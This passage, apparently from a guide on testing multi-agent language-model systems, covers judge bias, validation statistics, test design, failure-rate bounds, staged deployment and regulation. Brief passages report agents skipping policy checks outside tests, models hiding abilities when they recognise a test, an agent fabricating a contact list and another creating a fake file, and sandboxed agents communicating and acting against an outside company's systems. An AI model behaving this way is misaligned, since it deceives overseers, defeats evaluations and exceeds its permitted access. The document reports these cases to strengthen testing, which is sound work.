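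Judges also differ in severity. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, one Llama model gave an average of 30 points more than the human markers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer. The scores of all 12 judges still correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference does not affect a correlation. On the English essays, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much between judges as between trained people. If a team needs a score of 0.8 to pass, whether it passes may depend on which judge is used.

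A new version of the judge can have the same effect. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average essay mark by 133 points, so a tester who upgraded the judge between two tests of the same team could mistake the change for a decline in the team's work. Sunkavalli ran every judge through one company's platform, and changes in the platform's software may account for part of the difference.

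Rewording the criteria can also change how judges rank by severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the ranking stayed nearly the same (a Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). For the English rubric, τ was only 0.56, meaning about 22% of pairs of judges swapped order.

### Related models, order and length

A judge may favour text written by its own model, but this bias is hard to measure. If a judge gives its own model's answers 0.80 and a rival's 0.70, its own model may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with independent "gold" scores. If the gold score for its own model's answers were 0.77, the judge would have overrated them by 0.03.

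*Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two weaker Claude models did so very little, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was about as large as a 0.02 difference between two models' scores, which is small but could change the ranking of models with close scores.

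*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge preferred its own family's output 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points more often, but a Qwen judge 2.8 points less often. Because the direction varies, a tester cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. A simpler approach is to choose a judge from a family that none of the agents belongs to. The telecom study did not do this, as it used one model for everything. Using a separate family may not remove the bias entirely, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to themselves.

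The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges and presented the same pairs in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Harder questions often made judges less stable. Swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 13% of cases on one benchmark and 38% on a harder one, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more stable.

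The best-known bias, a preference for long answers, seems to have weakened. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for every judge, while studies of models from around 2023 had found much larger effects. They used only one set of instructions for the comparison, so a tester with different criteria should measure the effect again.

### Why zero temperature does not make a judge accurate

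A judge can also give the same transcript different scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had models score the same material three times and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On a benchmark of conversations, Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times each. The resulting uncertainty was small, but similar in size to the differences between models with neighbouring ranks.

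Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of this variation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one. Suppose the right score is 0.5, and the judge assigns a probability of 40% to "0.5" and 60% to "0.9". The judge would give the right score four times in ten at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it would give the wrong score every time.

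Experiments also show that more repeatable scores are not necessarily more accurate. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average spread of the scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.07 at temperature 0, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items at temperature 0, but its agreement with a second judge was much lower (alpha of 0.63). Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study, yet it was also among the most repeatable.

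Averaging many scores from one judge has the same limit as lowering the temperature. A score consists of the quality of the work plus three kinds of error:

score = quality + judge's severity + judge's misreading of this transcript + chance.

Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces only the variation between repeats. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the variance was 4,048 for differences in judges' severity, 3,716 for judges' different reactions to particular essays and topics, and 1,877 for repeated scoring. A single score from one judge therefore typically differed from the consensus of judges by √9,641, or about 98 points. With unlimited repeats, the difference would still be √7,764, or about 88 points. Errors shared by all the judges would be additional.

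A tester can still learn something from repeats at a higher temperature, because transcripts with widely varying scores are good candidates for human review.

### Validation against people

To find out whether a judge is accurate, a tester needs people to label some of the same transcripts without seeing its verdicts. The obvious measure is how often they agree, but when violations are rare this figure flatters the judge. Suppose a person and a judge each check 100 refund transcripts for violations:

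| | Person: violation | Person: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge: no violation | 6 | 88 | 94 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The model judge and the person agreed on 90 of the 100 transcripts, but the judge caught only two of the eight violations the person found. A judge that approved every transcript would have agreed with the person on 92.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

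κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall rates but assigned labels independently. In the example, both would say "violation" by chance with probability 0.06 × 0.08 and "no violation" with probability 0.94 × 0.92, so pₑ ≈ 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If each rater had found violations in half the transcripts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

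Kappa does not distinguish missed violations from false alarms, so the tester should also report each separately. It is also unstable when violations are rare. If the judge had caught one more of the eight violations, kappa would have risen to 0.35. Planting violations gives the tester a more reliable estimate of how many the judge catches, though they should resemble the ones that agents really commit.

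A large gap between agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement. On one benchmark, Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with people 85% of the time but has a kappa of 0.51, and they attribute the difference to chance. But if the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out the cases that people called ties.

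A judge that does well on one kind of material may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on that benchmark, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on one with objectively correct answers. The shop should therefore validate its judge on refund transcripts. At least two people should label them, because how often people agree with each other shows how much agreement the shop can reasonably expect from the judge.

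The same labels can correct a judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's study, subtracting each judge's average error on 100 essays with human marks reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points, and using only ten essays gave most of that gain. The correction made a larger difference at a pass mark of 600. The strictest of the cheap judges had failed 56% of all essays despite a passing human mark. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study.

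### A kappa of 0.88 between unknown raters

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, used 15 agents to simulate a year at a software company. They validated their judge with "Cohen's Kappa over 100 repeated samples" and report a value of 0.88. Kappa compares two sets of labels, but they do not identify the raters.

The word "repeated" suggests that one model scored the same material twice. If so, the figure measures repeatability, and a judge with a consistent bias could produce the same result. If the raters were two different models, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence, but they may share errors. The figure indicates how well the judge matches human judgement only if one rater was a person. The paper describes the work of its four human experts separately, without mentioning this comparison.

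Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide independently whether the agents had completed each task. They prompted both models to count partial work that clearly contributed to the goal. Two models that apply the same generous rule can agree closely and still produce a completion rate that is too high.

People reviewed 10% of these verdicts, and the researchers planned to repeat the evaluation if disagreement exceeded 10%. However, most of the models tested reportedly completed between 92% and 99% of their weekly tasks eventually. If those figures are right, a judge that marked every task complete would also have passed the review. The judges did respond to evidence, since removing important documents lowered the completion rate by about 50%. A better review would include enough unfinished tasks to measure how often the judges recognised them.

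### Other ways to check

A tester can reserve the judge for criteria that nothing else can check well.

| Method | Criteria it suits | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Results, such as the amount refunded | Needs a test environment and a known correct result |
| Static analysis of code | Forbidden functions, missing error handling | Cheap, but does not show whether the program works |
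| Execution of code | Crashes, speed, correct output | Needs a safe environment and covers only the inputs tried |
| Several unrelated judges | Clarity, relevance, quality of reasoning | Multiplies the cost, and the judges may share errors |
| Human review of a sample | Fairness, unusual cases, validation of judges | Slow and expensive, and people disagree |

The database comparison in τ-bench checks the final state. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar approach for single tool calls. A program that checks only the form of a call may accept an invented order number, whereas running the call and examining the result is more likely to expose it. Preparing the environment takes work because it must return to the same starting point before each run, but each check then takes almost no work. The tester can run formal checks on the logs for rules about how the agents reach the result.

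Code can also be checked in two other ways. One is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In the telecom system, Nezami and colleagues convert each program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and search the tree for forbidden or unsafe functions. The system also runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, to find crashes and slow operations.

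Using several judges can reduce the effect of each model's quirks, but Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent voters. How severe the average judgment is also depends on which models the tester includes. Disagreement between the judges may be more useful than their average, because it helps identify transcripts that a person should read.

A more thorough option is an auditor agent that designs tests, gives them to the agent and inspects the logs and the environment. The auditor used by Akshathala and colleagues found a missed configuration lookup and a skipped policy check in the scenario where the ordinary judge had given full marks. It cost $0.96 for three scenarios and took about 15 minutes, compared with $0.06 and 15 seconds for the judge. But the auditor also passed a cost-cutting agent on all six of its tests and noted that the agent adhered to policies, although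 the logs showed that the agent had consulted the policy in only a third of its ordinary runs. An agent may follow a procedure when tested on it and skip it otherwise.

Human review is best suited to criteria such as fairness, where people may reasonably disagree and the shop has to decide which view to adopt. Reading 100 transcripts at ten minutes each takes one person nearly 17 hours. The sample must include transcripts that the judge approved, because in the example with eight violations, someone who read only the six transcripts the judge flagged would find two of the violations and miss the other six.

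## From test results to a decision to deploy

Testers cannot run every possible team on every possible task, and a judge can score only the runs they carry out. Whoever decides whether to deploy a team therefore needs to know which versions the testers tried, how many times they ran each one, and how closely the tests resembled the real work.

### Covering every pair of settings

If each of n agents has m possible settings, there are mⁿ different teams. The telecom study, with five agents and three personas for each, needed 243. With ten agents it would have needed 59,049.

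A *pairwise covering design* is a much shorter list of teams. It guarantees only that, for any two agents, every combination of their settings appears in at least one team. Two agents with three settings each have nine combinations, so the list must contain at least nine teams. For five agents, 11 are enough:

| Team | Planner | Coordinator | Allocator | Coder | Analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
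| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | C | B | B | B |
| 3 | B | A | C | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | B | B | B | A |
| 7 | A | B | C | C | C |
| 8 | C | A | B | C | C |
| 9 | C | C | A | B | C |
| 10 | C | C | C | A | B |
| 11 | B | C | C | C | A |

Any two agents' columns together contain all nine combinations. After the first team, the next five teams are the pattern A C B B B shifted one place at a time, and the last five are A B C C C shifted the same way. For ten agents, 17 teams are enough. In the 11 teams above, the second five agents copy the settings of the first five. Six extra teams then give one setting to all of the first five and a different one to all of the second five.

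If two personas clashed so badly that every team containing both of them failed, these 11 teams would reveal it with less than 5% of the runs that the full set requires. But they can miss a fault that depends on the settings of three agents. Five agents form ten groups of three, each with 27 combinations of settings, and the 11 teams include only 110 of these 270 combinations. In the shop, for example, a wrong payment might occur only if the triage agent opens duplicate cases, the billing agent leaves out the order number and the refund agent relies on the billing agent's summary. If any two of these habits are harmless without the third, testing every pair may not expose the fault. A design that includes all 270 combinations needs at least 27 teams.

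Agents' behaviour also varies from run to run, so one run per team is rarely enough. Suppose a bad pair of personas makes a team fail in 30% of runs and appears in only one of the 11 teams. A single run of that team would have a 70% chance of missing the problem, while nine runs would have only a 4% chance. Running each team nine times takes 99 runs, still far fewer than 243. When a team fails, any of its ten pairs could be responsible, so the tester has to change one agent at a time to find the cause.

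The short list is less useful for comparing personas, because each setting appears in only three or four teams. It also leaves out other choices, such as the model behind an agent or the type of claim. A tester can add columns for these, but has to test different team sizes separately, since size alone can change what a group does.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the shop settles on one team, has it handle 300 test claims and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

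(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs the bound is 1%. A team that fails once in every hundred claims would still produce a clean record like this about one time in twenty.

The result therefore supports a failure rate below 1%, but it doesn't show that the team never fails. If the shop handles 100,000 claims a year, 1% would mean 1,000 wrong payments. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

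Repeated attempts to pass the test also weaken the evidence. Suppose a developer tests ten successive versions of the team on 300 fresh claims each and releases the first one with no failures. If every version fails on 1% of claims, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester writes only 30 claims and runs each one ten times, the results for the same claim will tend to agree. The formula for the effective number of voters gives a rough correction. With k runs per claim and a correlation of r between their results, n runs are worth about

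n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. For 300 runs with k = 10 and r = 0.5, this is about 55, which raises the bound from 1% to 5.5%. If each claim either always succeeds or always fails, the 300 runs are worth only 30, and the bound is 10%. For this purpose, 300 different claims are much better than 30 repeated ones, although the tester still needs repeats to measure consistency with pass^k.

Shared models cause a similar problem, because one misconception can affect every copy's decision in a run. If five copies each make one decision per run, 60 runs give an n of 60, not 300. The claims may also be less varied than they seem if one model wrote them all. The judge may also miss violations. If it catches only a quarter of them, as in the earlier example of 100 refund transcripts, the bound for 300 runs rises from 1% to 4%.

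Looking for rare failures directly is usually more efficient than waiting for them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions for this purpose in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. Suppose a manager's approval arrives late for one claim in 1,000, and the refund agent then pays too early half the time. The tester would need about 6,000 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Five runs in which the tester delays the approval would give a 97% chance. The shop would still have to find out from its own records how often approvals are late in practice, because these runs don't measure that.

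### How much scores vary between runs

The same randomness affects average scores. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out, a team that starts twice from exactly the same state may not end in the same place, so testers need repeated runs. The number of repeats required depends on how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from chance. If a test has T tasks and the team attempts each one k times, the variance of its average score is

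(variance between tasks) / T + (average variance within a task) / (kT).

Suppose a team is tested on 50 tasks, and it always succeeds on half of them and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. With one attempt per task, the standard error of that average is 5.7 percentage points. With four attempts it is 3.7, and with unlimited attempts it would still be 2.8, because another set of 50 tasks might be easier or harder.

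If the tester runs the same 50 tasks twice without changing anything, the two scores will typically differ by about 7 points. A 5-point rise after changing one persona is therefore little evidence that the change helped.

Repeated runs can be expensive. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simple simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a model. With 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in and 100 out per call, one run would have cost $5 at OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025. At that price, 300 runs would cost $1,500 and 30,000 would cost $150,000. Runs would cost far more if the agents reread a long conversation before every message.

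### Whether the results carry over

Even a precise score measures only how the agents performed in the test. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that use language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour, and asked whether each study had shown that its simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. They looked for a check on the mechanism or outcome the simulation was meant to explain, a comparison with data from real people, and results that hold up over repeated runs and changes to important settings.

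Of the 35 studies, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether a conversation seemed believable. Some had a language model make that judgement. A believable conversation may still be unlike a real one, since model-generated text tends to be longer, more polite and more articulate than what people write. One study reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which early likes and dislikes influence later ones, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people. Models may also reproduce well-known social patterns because their training data includes descriptions of them.

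Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies in which agents mainly complete tasks, so their figures do not describe tests of teams like the shop's. But a test of a refund team also needs simulated customers, like those in τ-bench, and the same three checks apply to them. The shop should use last year's claims to check whether the simulated customers make false claims, send repeated messages and leave out important details about as often as real customers do, which matters much more than whether their spelling is realistic. The tester should then vary the share of false claims and have a different model play the customers, to see whether the refund team still performs well.

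Simulations also leave things out, as Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report. The agents may have fewer tools than they will have in use, receive tidier information or work for too short a time. The 2026 report describes a failure that took days to unfold in the AI Village, an experiment in which models from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. An hour-long test could easily have missed how persistent the error was.

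To allow for such differences, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This doesn't work for a clean record, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound. With a safety factor of 3, the shop would use its 300 clean runs to plan for a failure rate of up to 3%. The factor is a judgement, and the 300 runs can't establish whether 3 is large enough.

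No fixed factor can correct test results for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may then hide abilities or follow rules more carefully than usual. A customer called "Test User 1" makes a test easy to recognise. Old claims with the personal details removed are harder to recognise as tests. Testers can also compare the agents' conduct on those claims with a sample of their later work to see whether it differs.

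### How test results go out of date

A valid test can also stop being valid after release. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) identify several causes. An agent's memory may fill with outdated assumptions, a tool may change the meaning of the data it returns, or the work itself may change. In their example, a rehabilitation-planning agent becomes less reliable after the codes for therapy slots change. Rerunning the original tests would not reveal this if they still used the old codes.

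Only 14 of the 262 papers in the review were mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time, the fewest for any of its five topics. Mirto and colleagues propose deciding in advance which changes invalidate earlier evidence and which tests the developer must then repeat. Planning for this is especially important for developers who use another company's model, because an update can change every agent in a homogeneous team at once. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues argue that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent for testing purposes.

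If a customer has an AI assistant write to the triage agent, the assistant in effect joins the shop's team, and the shop may not know it. The refund then depends partly on an agent that the shop neither chose nor tested. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn companies not to assume that they control every agent in such a system. The assistant might send a hundred polite follow-up messages, which few human customers would do, so the shop should test for this even if none of its customers use assistants yet.

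### Testing in stages

No single test settles whether the team is fit for use, so it makes sense to test it where it could do more damage only as the evidence improves. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues sets out four stages: simplified simulations, an isolated sandbox with realistic conditions, a limited pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, testers should find out why before continuing. In 2026 Reid and colleagues added that testers should begin in the sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then add more as their trust in the controls grows.

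Before testing the full team, developers can run two stages of tests that need fewer resources. Testing each agent separately finds faults that don't depend on its teammates, and testing agents in pairs shows whether information is lost when one hands work to the other.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | Whether each can do its own job | Effects of teammates |
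| Pairs | Lost or misunderstood information at hand-offs | Faults that need three or more agents |
| Whole team in a simulation | Spreading errors, loops and false agreement | Differences between simulated and real customers |
| Sandbox | Problems with realistic tools and data | Customers' reactions, and gaps in the isolation |
| Limited pilot | Problems with real claims | Faults that the extra supervision prevents |
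| Monitored deployment | Rare failures and gradual changes | Failures that nobody thought to monitor |

The sandbox stage relies on the isolation working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July had communicated with one another and acted together against an outside company's systems. A test can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Before putting capable agents into a sandbox, a tester should use a harmless program to check that nothing inside can reach the internet or other agents except through approved channels. The sandbox should also contain no real passwords or payment details, and someone should be able to stop every agent at once.

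Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults in the sandbox where agents, tools and memory connect. A tester can make an agent unavailable, corrupt an intermediate result, delay a reply or make two tools return conflicting results, then record whether the team contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. Their 2025 report applies this to a team that manages a factory's supplies. The tester plants a single figure, "105K units", that the forecasting agent may misread, then measures how much the error costs in unnecessary materials, overtime and transport, and how long a manager takes to find its source.

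The people who supervise the agents need testing too. The shop relies on a member of staff to approve refunds above £50, but someone who sees hundreds of reasonable requests a day may begin to approve them without thinking. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known bad cases among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The shop could also give the same cases to reviewers who have plenty of time. If they catch nine out of ten then, but only four at the usual pace, the shop needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

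A successful pilot can be misleading for the same reason. Staff who watch a small pilot closely may correct misunderstandings between agents before they cause harm, and the team may then fail when supervision becomes lighter. Recording every correction would show how often the team needed one. Towards the end of the pilot, the shop could also reduce supervision to the level planned for deployment while keeping the number of claims small.

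### Why tests of the parts do not certify the team

Stages would be less important if a developer could use the properties of a team's members to prove that the team is safe. Mirto and colleagues found no method for doing this with language-model agents that communicate freely. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 47 were mainly about multi-agent systems. Most of those used benchmarks, and none used an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Benchmarks can show how often a particular team failed on particular tasks, but testers cannot infer from them how a new combination of agents will behave.

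One person decided which papers to include in the review, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the studies, so their counts show what people have published rather than how good the evidence is. The review covers only work that was public by the end of March 2026. It is still good evidence that no such method is in common use, but it does not prove that one is impossible.

Engineers already combine guarantees about the parts of conventional software using *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part's guarantee depends on the other parts meeting theirs. Suppose the billing agent guarantees that every case includes the right order number and the total already refunded. The refund agent guarantees that, given this information, it will never pay more than the remaining price. Together, these guarantees ensure that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid, as long as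 it handles payments for an order one at a time.

Ordinary software can enforce both guarantees by filling in the two fields from the database and rejecting any payment that is too large. But it can't enforce a guarantee that the billing agent will "describe the complaint fairly". According to Mirto and colleagues, methods for verifying older multi-agent systems are only partly useful here, because those systems had limited vocabularies and fixed programs.

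A developer can therefore make a team easier to validate by making it depend less on free conversation between agents. Some companies already do this. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that customer-facing systems often have only one active agent at a time. A routing agent forwards the customer's full original message, so the specialist agent does not have to rely on a summary. This limits what the agents can achieve together, but it also removes many of the ways they can mislead each other.

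### What is binding and what is advice

Neither of the Gradient Institute's reports is binding, so a company can use, change or ignore the proposed stages. The Australian government supported the first report and paid for the second, but a disclaimer in the second says that the government does not guarantee the report's contents or commit itself to any course of action.

Medical devices are subject to stricter rules. Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep documentation and monitor their products after sale. The European guidance that explains these duties is not binding. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI-enabled device, but its guidance on managing such software throughout its life is still a draft. Even the agency's final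 guidance is not legally binding, though a manufacturer that needs the agency's approval has a strong reason to follow it.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and an ordinary refund team would probably not count as high-risk. The shop would still have to obey the usual laws on refunds and personal data, even if agents handle the claims. Companies can also make advice binding by contract. For example, an online marketplace could require every seller's agents to pass certain tests before they connect to its systems.

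### Setting the conditions for release

Tests can help estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, but they can't determine whether that risk is acceptable. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000 calls the first task risk analysis and the second risk evaluation. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers only identifying and analysing risks, because what counts as acceptable depends on the organisation and the use.

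The shop can judge the risk for itself by multiplying the failure rate by the possible loss per failure. Suppose its payment software caps refunds at £50 per order unless a person approves more. With 300 clean runs and a safety factor of 3, the shop plans for wrong payments on up to 3% of claims. In a pilot of 1,000 claims, that would be up to 30 wrong payments and a loss of at most £1,500. In a full year of 100,000 claims, it would be up to 3,000 wrong payments and £150,000. A shopkeeper could reasonably accept the risk of the pilot but not that of the full year.

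If staff then check all 1,000 pilot claims and find no wrong payments, the upper bound falls to 0.3%. These were real claims, so the shop no longer needs a safety factor for the simulation, provided that later claims are similar and the team and its supervision stay the same. The planned loss for the year falls to £15,000. The calculation covers only wrong payments. A team that rejected every claim would make none, so the shop should set a separate limit for refusals.

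The shop should set these limits before it sees the results, because a developer who has spent months on a team will be tempted to find a reason why 2% is good enough. The conditions should be stricter when agents can do more without approval or when mistakes are harder to reverse. They should also cover what happens after release. For example, the shop might decide to repeat the whole-team tests after any change of model and to suspend automatic payments if anyone finds a refund larger than the price of the order.

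This approach works because a refund agent has only a few possible actions. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do, which nobody can provide for a general office assistant. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent systems never get beyond experiments for this reason. The usual remedy is to restrict what the agents can do, but that rules out many of the uses that make them attractive.

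Reid and colleagues mention two alternatives to approving the agent once. The first is to approve each of its plans, which suits occasional large tasks better than thousands of small refunds. The second is to treat the agent like an apprentice who earns more responsibility through a record of good work. They point out that an AI system, unlike an apprentice, can't be held accountable for what it does, so a person still has to be. The agent's record is also less durable than an employee's, because a model update can replace the agent that earned it.
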